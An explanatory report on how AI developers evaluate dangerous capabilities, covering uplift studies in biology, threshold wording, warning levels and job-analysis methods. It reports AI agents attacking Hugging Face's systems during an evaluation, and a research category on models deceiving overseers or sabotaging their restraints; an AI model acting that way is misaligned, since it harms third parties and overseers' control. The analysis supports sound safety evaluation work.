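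**There is a credible path.** OpenAI requires only that it be possible to identify a causal path, and an imaginative person could usually identify one from almost any skill to catastrophe. Evaluators can be stricter by asking people who know each step whether anyone has done it before in any setting, and what usually goes wrong. If nobody can explain how a step would work, evaluators should probably set the path aside until somebody can. They shouldn't require a precedent for the whole path, because there may be none only because everyone so far has lacked the expertise, which a model could supply.

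The premise that a step is a bottleneck for a given actor is probably the hardest to support. Evaluators can't observe large numbers of people trying to start an epidemic and record where they fail, so they rely on a few historical cases and the opinions of experts, who may overestimate how much their own expertise matters. Most people might also be held back by a lack of desire to kill anyone, and better laboratory assistance wouldn't change that.

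Evaluators can still use a harmless exercise to test part of the premise that a lack of knowledge holds back people who want to do harm. They could give one group of novices an expert to phone and give another group no expert. If the groups do equally well, a lack of advice probably isn't what stops novices at that exercise. If the group with the expert does much better, that supports the premise, at least for people who resemble the volunteers. There may be very few people who want to do harm, which matters for the total risk, but a lack of knowledge could still be what holds them back.

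**The model relaxes the bottleneck.** Critics often point out that textbooks, search engines or other models offer the same help. The risk a model adds to what exists without it is called marginal risk, and its size depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 1% of the time with the tools of 2021. Four developers then release models one after another, each raising the rate by one percentage point over the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully say its model added only one point, but the rate has risen from 1% to 5%. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 would show the whole increase.

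The problem with a fixed baseline is that withholding a model may prevent very little harm if anyone can already download another that gives the same help. Google DeepMind takes this into account when deciding whether the risk from a release is acceptable. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably capable system without similar protection. But it must judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

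The fixed baseline is better for choosing what to test, because with a moving baseline a capability could drop off the list once many models had it, which might be when it posed the greatest total risk. The moving baseline is useful when a developer is judging how much risk one more release would add.

**The remaining bottlenecks don't cancel the effect.** An attacker who gets past one obstacle still faces the others. In the simplest case, an attack has three steps whose chances of success are independent:

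P(success) = P(plan) × P(materials) × P(release)

Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of making a workable plan, a 5% chance of getting the materials and a 20% chance of carrying out the release. The chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9%, so more than 99% of attempts still fail.

The model has made success nine times as likely, even though the other two steps may still provide most of the protection. The increase would be the same whatever the chances at those steps, as long as neither was zero. With 100 attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which is a serious change if one success could kill thousands of people. Gains at several steps multiply, so doubling the chance at each of the three would make success eight times as likely.

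Helping people with one step of an attack may not make an attack more likely if their chances of completing each step aren't independent. Suppose that only ten of 100 would-be attackers can get into a laboratory, and those ten are trained biologists who could already make a good plan. Helping the other 90 to plan would achieve nothing. Help with one step also makes no difference if another step is practically impossible, as getting fissile material may be for a lone individual. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether the people a model helps with one step could complete the others, which a test of the model alone can't show.

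### Coding, persuasion and dual-use biology

General coding skill doesn't fit the five premises well when the feared outcome is a cyberattack. The outcome can be severe and the path is credible, but most capable attackers can already program, so ordinary programming isn't their bottleneck. It might be one for someone with no technical background, but so might reading English, which nobody proposes to list as a dangerous capability. A skill that contributes to almost every path is too broad to be a useful evaluation target.

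A narrower description works much better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes the company's first model to reach its highest cybersecurity threshold. When suitably equipped, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. That ability could remove a bottleneck even for skilled attackers, who have limited time to look for flaws.

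General coding skill is still a useful warning sign. Google DeepMind uses general capability benchmarks, among other things, to help decide whether a new model version has improved enough to need a fuller assessment. It also evaluates reasoning, tool use and other "cross-cutting" capabilities without treating each as a separate risk domain.

The case for putting general coding skill on the list is much stronger when the feared outcome is AI progress too rapid for people to oversee than when it is cyberattacks. In the first case, the actor is the AI company itself, and a shortage of skilled research engineers may well be one of its bottlenecks. OpenAI's lower threshold for AI self-improvement is a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and general coding skill is a large part of that capability. Other bottlenecks, such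 as computing power for experiments, could still limit the effect.

The bottleneck premise is hard to support for persuasion. An influence operation needs messages, but it also needs an audience that sees them and trusts the source. If attention and trust are scarce, better messages may not help much. The path from messages to harm is also hard to trace, since many other things affect how people vote or what they believe. Even a successful operation might not cause harm of the kind OpenAI tracks.

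The argument is stronger when a model has to persuade one particular person. Suppose an attacker needs a password from an employee at a power company. The outcome is an attack on the power supply, and the bottleneck is the employee's caution, which a model that can hold a convincing phone conversation might overcome. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access) where an attack requires it. An evaluator could therefore reject mass persuasion as a target but include the manipulation of individuals in a test of cyberattacks.

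Someone who knows why cell cultures die can use that knowledge to make a vaccine or to grow a pathogen. All five premises could be true of a model with this kind of biological knowledge even if it saved far more lives than it endangered, because the premises cover only harm. A capability can therefore be dangerous in this sense without being bad on balance. OpenAI's own description of the category mentions discoveries and cures before weapons.

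Defensive uses can also weaken the argument that a capability is dangerous, if they make an attack less likely to succeed or less damaging. How much they weaken it probably depends on how quickly the defence can be deployed. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days of learning about a flaw. A new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and an epidemic can spread in the meantime. Defensive benefits are therefore less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity, although better detection or treatments prepared in advance would narrow the gap.

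The best response to dual-use knowledge may therefore be to test for it and control who gets the most sensitive help. A vaccine researcher can show credentials that most attackers lack. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes "trust-based access", which limits a capability to people who are unlikely to misuse it. This safeguard would be less useful against a virologist who became an attacker, and it wouldn't help if someone stole the model's weights.

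### What if evaluators miss a path?

The five-premise argument works only for paths that somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators would have to find every path a malicious actor could find. This objection is hard to answer completely, because attackers need only one path that works and can keep looking for it after the evaluators publish their results.

Agreement among developers is less reassuring because they read each other's work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies capability thresholds as an element shared by the safety policies of 12 developers. But OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria, and Google DeepMind lists policies from OpenAI and Anthropic among its influences. If one company missed a path to harm, the others could easily have missed it for the same reason.

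However, evaluators don't always need to know the whole path. Many plots to cause an epidemic would require someone to produce a working pathogen. If evaluators had strong evidence that a model couldn't help with this step, they would have some protection even against plots they had never imagined, provided the attackers couldn't produce the pathogen without the model. Evaluators should therefore prefer to measure capabilities that many paths require. This works less well for cyberattacks, which can take many forms, and worse still for manipulation.

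Evaluators can track a dangerous capability and still overlook the circumstances in which it causes harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Developers often picture a malicious customer using a finished product, but no such customer was involved in this incident. OpenAI had been tracking cyber capabilities for years, but it acknowledged in an August statement that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered all training and use of models with tools. It then required stronger isolation for such work and expanded the monitoring.

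Developers have several ways to look for risks that aren't on their lists. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included a workstream for "unknown unknowns". The current version has Research Categories, which OpenAI reviews periodically and can promote to the tracked list. Google DeepMind continues to search for new risk domains and tries to learn from incidents after release. Under the EU code, developers must consider broad types of harm to health, safety, rights and society, which might lead them to a risk that their own categories exclude.

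OpenAI's Research Categories include "undermining safeguards", which covers a model's ability and tendency to deceive its overseers or sabotage the systems that restrain it. Under its proposed response, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards can withstand this behaviour only if the model also has a high level of capability in a tracked category. This is sensible if the tracked categories include every capability a model would need to cause severe harm, but if any are missing, a model could be deceptive and dangerous without triggering the requirement.

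Monitoring after release can catch some of what evaluators miss, since developers can see what people try to do with a model. It is a reasonable way to discover new kinds of fraud, where early cases may provide a warning that protects many more people. But with an engineered epidemic, the first successful attack could be disastrous, and developers can't recall model weights once they are published. In those cases, a developer that can't list with much confidence the ways a model could be used to cause harm has a reason to add safeguards before anyone has shown that a particular one works.

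## Whose ability is measured, and at what level

Whether a model relaxes a bottleneck depends on the person using it as well as on the model. Suppose the virology model, working alone, finds the fault in 60% of the failed procedures. Novices find it in 10% with internet search alone and in 40% with both search and the model. A developer should look at the 60% if the worry is an AI agent acting without human direction, and at the 40% if the question is how often attackers could succeed with the model's help. To judge whether releasing the model would make things worse, the developer needs the gap between 10% and 40%, which evaluators call uplift.

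A person can be very dangerous with a model and still get little uplift from it. A trained virologist might diagnose 70% of a set of cases unaided and 75% with the model. She is much more capable than a novice with the same model, but the model adds only five percentage points to her success rate.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore recommends that uplift studies test the model alone, people with ordinary tools, and people with the model. Testing the model alone helps show whether people are contributing anything or just passing on its answers. In the example, novices with the model do worse than the model alone, perhaps because they describe the problem badly or reject correct answers. With practice they might get closer to 60%, so uplift can grow without any change to the model.

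### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Let p₀ be the chance of success with the baseline tools, and p₁ the chance with the model as well. Researchers report uplift in three ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.7 raises those odds to 1.175, which is a 54% chance of success. If 2% of people succeed without the model, the same odds ratio raises the success rate to about 9%.

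| Success without the model | Success with it, if the odds ratio is 4.7 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 7 points | 4.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 34 points | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |

The figure of 4.7 comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes a study of non-experts writing laboratory protocols. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described success with a model as "almost five times more likely". That is about right if hardly anyone succeeded with the internet alone, but if 20% did, people with a model were only 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

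The difference between two success rates is the best measure for counting extra successes at a single step. With 1,000 attempts, going from 2% to 9% adds about 70 successes. The ratio between the rates is more useful for a project with several independent steps, because the ratios for each step multiply.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* prefers the ratio. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. This rule works badly in small samples. If none of 20 novices succeed with search and one of 20 succeeds with the model, the measured ratio is infinite, even though the one success could easily be luck.

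Ratios of quality scores can also mislead. The Institute marks model-written protocols out of ten and considers anything below five infeasible. A protocol that improves from 2 to 4 doubles its score but is still infeasible, while one that improves from 4 to 6 becomes feasible with only a 50% increase.

All three measures will be smaller if the baseline is a good existing model instead of the tools of 2021.

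### Three measures of biological help

The Institute's knowledge tests measure the model alone. Its biology test has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts, mostly people with PhDs, scored 38%. The best models of 2025 scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by a researcher who helped run the wet-lab trial described below (METR, 2026).

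The protocol study measured what people could do with a model. Non-experts used either frontier models or only the internet to write protocols for viral recovery (recreating a virus). The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group succeeded, that interval would correspond to a success rate of 41% to 66% with the models. The Institute also checked in a laboratory that some model-written protocols work. But a protocol that works when trained people follow it can still be too difficult for the non-expert who wrote it with a model's help.

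Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

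The available models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they were released in August. None of the models had safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched on.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

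Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results across tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, they estimated a multiplier of only 1.32, compared with the 2.9 or so you would get by multiplying 1.42 by itself for three tasks. This is probably because the models helped less with some tasks, and because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others anyway.

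The low completion rates also made the trial less informative than the researchers had hoped. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a small effect but better evidence against a very large one. An odds ratio of 4.7 would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 25%, which the trial would probably have detected.

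| Measure | What it compares | Result | Models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Models with human experts | Up to 60% above the expert score | Released up to October 2025 | Whether people can get and use the answers |
| Protocol study | Non-experts with models and with the internet alone | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Frontier models of the period | Carrying out the protocol |
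| Wet-lab trial | Novices with models and with the internet alone | 5.2% against 6.6% for the core tasks; about 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task | Mid-2025, with two added in August | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the steps into one project |

The results may have diverged partly because novices needed to see techniques demonstrated. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models also gave wrong answers that novices couldn't easily recognise. They often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so although the model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, it was no more likely to ask for the right ones. The Institute found a similar weakness when it tested models alone. They could retrieve DNA sequences but struggled to put them in the right order.

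The participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have helped. METR points out that such trials measure a model's abilities together with people's skill at using it, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the result.

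How reassuring the trial is depends on how much uplift would have been worrying. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers choose the smallest worrying effect in advance, and gives a fivefold ratio as an example. The pooled interval rules out a fivefold effect on a typical task but not a doubling.

The trial provides even less reassurance about newer models. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, but fitting such a formula would require results from many trials. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, and METR thinks finding people who can run such studies well is a bigger obstacle than money.

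### What the people who run uplift studies say

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies, only one of whom worked at an AI company. They described nine kinds of problem, several of which tend to make measured uplift too low. Two of the wet-lab trial's authors also worked on the interview study.

People are still learning to use AI, so the uplift a study measures may change over time. An interviewee thought that a complete beginner might show little uplift today and succeed at the same task after six months of practice. People in the control group can also cheat, since a chatbot is much easier to get hold of than the drug in a drug trial. In the wet-lab trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI tools occasionally, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Participants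 can also pass on what they learned from a model to people in the control group, which narrows the gap between the groups.

Other problems could push the result either way. Participants know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Students may be less determined than real attackers, or more competent. A company can also change a model during a study, and one interviewee had seen a model start refusing more often. Paskov and colleagues consider this the only one of the nine problems that is unique to language models. In the wet-lab trial, the researchers deliberately added new models as they appeared, so they measured the effect of what three companies offered that summer rather than the effect of any single model.

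Choosing a control group is getting harder because companies have built AI into so many ordinary tools. A group without AI provides a clear comparison, but it may no longer reflect how people work. Researchers also have to restrict participants to one or a few paths to make a study possible, and a lack of uplift on one path doesn't rule out uplift on another.

Readers often can't tell what a study measured. One interviewee complained that developers' reports may not specify whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. Readers also confuse how well people use a model now with how well they would use it after several years of practice. That future ability matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw them later.

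The interviewees suggested fixes, including frozen versions of models, shared libraries of tasks, and an amnesty after the study for people who admit to cheating. They also suggested training participants to use AI. Training would reduce the differences between participants, but it would also change what the study measures. A study of well-trained users estimates what skilled attackers could do, while a study of ordinary volunteers is closer to what most people would manage today. Both estimates are useful, but the first is probably more important for safety decisions.

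### How threshold wording defines the construct

A capability threshold also needs an actor, a task, an amount of help and a baseline. If the wording leaves one vague, the test's designers have to decide what it means. In October 2024, Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them.

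Careful readers could disagree about how this wording applies to the wet-lab trial. One might conclude that the models didn't help significantly, because the model group was no more likely to finish. Another might reply that this group got further at almost every step, and that the threshold concerns "individuals or groups", not averages. Suppose a model does nothing for 95% of novices but raises the other 5% from a 1% chance of success to 61%. The average chance of success rises by only three percentage points, which a trial of 153 people would probably miss, even though a few people have become much more dangerous.

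Anthropic now has separate thresholds for non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Its description of the more capable actor has changed several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for substantially helping "moderately resourced state programs", according to its list of policy updates. CB-2 later referred to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, CB-2 has required that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary.

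The two wordings seem to describe different constructs, although Anthropic (2026) explained that the May revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas reports that the company regards it as a clarification. A model that halves the time an expert team needs helps the team a great deal, even if it couldn't replace any of its members. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but hadn't crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true under the new wording, but a reader applying the older one might reasonably have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

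OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful extra help that enables them to create known threats. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. Only this last condition concerns what the model can do alone rather than how much it helps a person.

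| Wording | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Novice" or "basic technical background" | Someone with a biology degree | Someone with any science degree, including physics |
| "Significantly help" | Many more people complete the whole project | People complete one difficult step sooner or more often |
| "Well-resourced" | A state laboratory with experienced staff | A rich person who can buy equipment but has no expertise |
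| "Novel" | An agent unlike any that exists | A known virus altered to escape a vaccine |
| "Enable" an expert | Make possible what the expert could never have done | Reduce ten years of work to one |

Each choice could change whom evaluators recruit or what they count as success. A developer can't remove all the ambiguity, but it can specify what result would count as significant help. For example, it could set the threshold at a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of science graduates without laboratory experience who complete a named task within eight weeks, compared with similar people using search. People could still object to the number or the task before seeing the results.

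### Should there be warning levels in between?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons describe outcomes that nobody can ethically test from start to finish. This makes it harder to show that a model has crossed a threshold than to argue that it hasn't. Showing a crossing requires evidence about almost every step of a weapons project, while a single step where the model fails or the evidence is missing is enough to argue against one. A developer may add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did for novel weapons with Mythos 5, but outsiders can't know in advance what evidence would lead it to do so.

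Intermediate warning levels would tie specific responses to results that developers can measure. In the virology example, the developer might start building filters once the model outperforms virologists at troubleshooting, and switch them on once a trial shows that novices with the model complete a difficult laboratory step much more often. METR's argument about timing supports this approach, because safeguards can take months to build and developers need to know when to start as well as when the safeguards must be ready. Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels already serve a similar purpose.

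Irregular, a company that tests AI security, describes one way to set such levels for the model alone in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. It groups tasks by difficulty, runs each several times, and finds the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a chosen cut-off, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of level 3 tasks, 12% of level 4 tasks and 2% of level 5 tasks. With a 10% cut-off it reaches level 4, but with a 50% cut-off it reaches only level 3. A low cut-off makes sense if an attacker can easily try again, and a higher one may be better if a failed attempt would alert the police. Irregular also notes that different combinations of capabilities may each be enough for the same attack, so a warning level based on one skill could miss a dangerous combination.

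One objection to intermediate levels is that partial evidence can be misleading. Models had outperformed virologists on troubleshooting questions before the wet-lab trial found little effect on novices. Restricting models because of those earlier results would have hindered biologists, whose legitimate requests filters sometimes block, without a demonstrated benefit. Developers could also set each level just above what their current model can do. And people might stop paying attention to warning levels if new models kept crossing them without anything bad happening.

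The measurements may also be too noisy. If 55% of novices complete a step with search alone, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point rise. That is about twice the size of the wet-lab trial, which was the largest of its kind.

These objections are strongest when crossing a level automatically restricts what people can do with a model. They are much weaker when crossing it only requires the developer to build filters, recruit outside experts or commission a trial, because a false alarm then mainly wastes money and staff time. The level that prompts a trial has to be low enough to leave time for one, since the wet-lab trial took a team of four more than a year.

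## How job analysis and competency modelling define what to test

A threshold based on how many novices complete a named task depends heavily on the choice of task. Choosing it well requires knowing what the whole project involves and what people need in order to do it. Employers face a similar problem when they design hiring tests, because they can't watch every applicant do the job for a year before hiring. Industrial and organisational psychologists, who study people at work, have two main methods for deciding what such tests should measure.

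Job analysis starts with the tasks that make up a job and identifies the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics (KSAOs) a person needs to perform them. Competency modelling starts with the attributes themselves, especially those that distinguish people who do the job very well. Dorsey and Oppler, who wrote about comparing human and AI abilities for the OECD, say job analysis has to return to the tasks it started with. Test developers infer KSAOs from the tasks, build a test of the KSAOs, and then collect evidence that the results are related to how people perform the tasks.

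### A job analysis of lifeguards

Suppose a town swimming pool hires the lifeguard applicants who swim 200 metres fastest. The manager suspects this is a poor test and asks a psychologist to design a better one. She roughly follows the procedure that speakers described in the National Academies' *Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2017), a chapter from a workshop on hiring forensic examiners.

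She first meets the managers to agree on what the new test is for. Then she interviews current lifeguards and their supervisors, who are the subject-matter experts, and turns their answers into task statements. A good task statement specifies an action and its purpose, such as "scans an assigned part of the pool to spot swimmers in difficulty". "Responsible for safety" is a bad one because nobody could say how often a lifeguard does it. A real list might have a hundred statements or more, but six are enough here.

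Next, she sends the list to all the lifeguards and supervisors, who rate how often lifeguards perform each task and how important it is.

| Task | Frequency (1–5) | Importance (1–5) | Frequency × importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan part of the pool for swimmers in difficulty | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Tell children to stop running | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Test the chlorine level | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Pull a struggling swimmer out | 1 | 5 | 5 |
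| Resuscitate someone who isn't breathing | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Put away the lane ropes | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The psychologist keeps every task with an importance of at least 4, however rare it is, and any other task whose two ratings multiply to at least 12. This rule drops only the lane ropes. Ranking the tasks by the product alone would put saving a life barely above putting away ropes.

She then has to work out which KSAOs the remaining tasks require. No formula produces this list. She relies on the experts and on psychologists' research into how people differ, and proposes five attributes. A panel of experts rates how much each task depends on each attribute, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (heavily), which gives a matrix:

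| Task (importance) | Sustained attention | Strong swimming | Resuscitation skill | Clear instructions | Pool chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the pool (5) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull a swimmer out (5) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resuscitate (5) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop children running (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Test the chlorine (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The matrix lets anyone trace an attribute back to the tasks that justify testing it. If somebody suggested testing applicants' arithmetic, anyone could check the matrix for tasks that require it.

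Some attributes matter for the job but not for hiring. Nancy Tippins, a speaker at the National Academies workshop, said it would be inappropriate to test applicants on a skill they will learn after starting work. In the first week, the pool teaches every new lifeguard to test chlorine, so the psychologist leaves pool chemistry out of the hiring test.

To write the test plan, she multiplies each link by the importance of the task and adds up the columns. Sustained attention gets 15 + 5 + 3 = 23 points, clear instructions 19, and strong swimming and resuscitation 15 each. Out of 72 points, these are about 32%, 26%, 21% and 21%. The plan also specifies how to test each attribute. Applicants will watch videos of a crowded pool and press a button when a swimmer gets into trouble, tow a dummy 25 metres, resuscitate another dummy, and deal with an actor playing a stubborn teenager.

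The weights shouldn't be taken too literally. Giving clear instructions has a higher weight than swimming only because several tasks depend on it a little, and speaking clearly can't make up for being unable to tow a drowning person. The pool therefore needs a minimum standard for swimming as well as a total score. A participant at the workshop said that certification exams for fingerprint examiners similarly allow some wrong answers on the knowledge questions but no missed identifications on the practical part.

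Even so, the analysis has changed what the pool tests for. The old swim test measured a skill lifeguards use a few times a year and did not measure watching the pool, which fills most of their day. It was also a poor measure of the swimming they do need, since a rescuer in a 25-metre pool never has to swim 200 metres but does have to tow someone.

### Critical incidents and a national database

Questionnaires about tasks can miss what makes a task hard. "Scans the pool", for example, sounds easy. To find out why lifeguards fail at it, the psychologist could use the critical incident technique. She would ask lifeguards and supervisors to describe particular occasions when someone did the job notably well or badly, including what led up to the event, what the person did, and what happened as a result. Flanagan (1954) described the technique, which grew out of wartime work on selecting American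 aircrews, in *The critical incident technique*.

One lifeguard might describe a colleague who was watching some boys shout and splash while a girl nearby went under silently. Another might recall someone who noticed that a child was no longer on the steps. After sorting many such stories into groups, the psychologist might conclude that good lifeguards keep track of quiet swimmers and don't just react to noise. She would then include swimmers who get into trouble quietly in her test videos, because the test would be easier than the job if they all waved and screamed. She can stop collecting stories once new ones rarely add a new kind of behaviour.

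*The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recommends the technique as a complement to task analysis. This seems right, because incidents are a poor guide to ordinary work. People remember recent and dramatic events best, and may not volunteer their own mistakes. Lifeguards, for example, don't report the hours they spend watching the water when nothing happens, although those hours make up most of the job.

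Analysts can also start from existing descriptions of work. The US Department of Labor's database, O*NET, covers nearly 1,000 occupations. Dorsey and Oppler count more than 20,000 occupation-specific tasks in it, about 2,000 "detailed" work activities and 300 broader "intermediate" ones. O*NET also rates occupations on the same 52 abilities, 35 skills and 33 areas of knowledge, so analysts can compare jobs as different as lifeguard and air traffic controller.

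General descriptions are easier to reuse but less informative about any one job. O*NET puts lifeguards in the same category as ski patrols, and a list of tasks that fits both is too general to help a pool test whether lifeguards notice a silent child. Specific descriptions are more informative but hard to reuse. Dorsey and Oppler assume that a typical professional exam has 160 questions and calculate that experts would have to make about 160,000 judgements to cover 1,000 occupations, few of which would apply to more than one occupation. They suggest collecting judgements at several levels of detail for a sample of occupations and checking whether the general ones lead to the same conclusions as the specific ones. If they do, later analysts can save a lot of work by collecting only the general ones.

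### What nine experts out of ten can show

The test plan determines how much of the test should cover each attribute, but someone still has to write the questions and decide which ones belong. Suppose the pool adds a written section on rescue and resuscitation, and the psychologist has 40 draft questions. In 1975, the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to measure whether experts think a question belongs in a test. Each member of a panel classifies what the question measures as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Scribbr's *What Is Content Validity?* gives the formula for the content validity ratio, in which n is the number of experts who choose "essential" and N is the size of the panel:

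content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the question essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If nine out of ten call it essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. The content validity index is the average ratio over all the questions.

A small panel can agree by luck. If ten experts each tossed a coin to decide whether a question was essential, nine or more would say yes about 1% of the time, and eight or more about 5% of the time. With five experts, all five would say yes about 3% of the time. Test developers therefore look up the lowest content validity ratio that chance is unlikely to produce in a panel of a given size. Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, corrected and extended the original table of these values.

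Missing questions are probably a bigger problem than luck. Statistics By Jim notes that the ratio separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but can't identify anything missing. If none of the 40 draft questions covered how to recognise a swimmer in trouble, every one of them could still get a ratio of 1, and the test would get a perfect score for content despite serious construct underrepresentation. The psychologist can reduce this risk by asking a separate group of experts what the test should include before showing them the draft.

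The experts could also all make the same mistake. Ten lifeguards who learned resuscitation from the same outdated manual would agree that a question about an abandoned technique was essential. Even a question that deserves its ratio of 0.8 may not help the pool choose between applicants, because they all get it right or because the wording gives the answer away. The formula doesn't use applicants' answers, so the ratio can't show how well the question works in practice. To find out, the psychologist has to try the test on real people and see which questions the better lifeguards answer correctly.

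### Starting from the best performers

In 1973, the psychologist David McClelland argued that intelligence and personality tests predicted job performance poorly. He proposed comparing people who excel at a job with average performers, and testing for whatever distinguishes them. Competency modelling grew largely out of this idea. Du, Xin and Wang (2026) describe the classic version of the method in *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models*.

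The analyst picks a group of high performers and a group of average ones. She interviews both about specific events at work and presses for details of what they did and thought, because people flatter themselves when they describe their general qualities. Experts then read the transcripts and look for attributes that appear more often among the high performers. These attributes, each with a name and a description, make up the competency model. In principle, the analyst then uses questionnaires or exercises to check the model on employees she did not interview, before the organisation uses it to hire, train or promote people.

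The interviews have a lot in common with critical incidents, and in practice the two methods overlap. But they differ in three important ways:

| | Job analysis | Competency modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | The tasks of a particular job | Attributes of people, often shared by many jobs |
| Whose needs shape the list | The job as people currently do it | The organisation's goals as well as the job |
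| What earns an attribute a place | Some important task requires it | It distinguishes high performers from average ones, or serves the organisation's strategy |

According to Du and colleagues, a 2011 account of good practice by Campion and colleagues treats competency modelling's link to strategy and its focus on high performers as the main differences from job analysis. Suppose a swimming pool wants to attract families who are nervous about water. A competency model for its lifeguards might include "puts anxious visitors at ease", even though no lifeguard had mentioned this as a task. Job analysis would probably miss it, because it describes the work that people already do.

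Focusing on high performers can leave essential abilities out of a competency model, which matters when choosing what to test. If all of a pool's lifeguards swim well, swimming won't distinguish the best from the average, so it could disappear from the model even though every lifeguard must be able to swim. Comparing good performers with average ones shows what makes the difference among people who can already do the job, but little about what they all need. To discover that, the analyst would have to include people who failed at the job, or go back to analysing its tasks.

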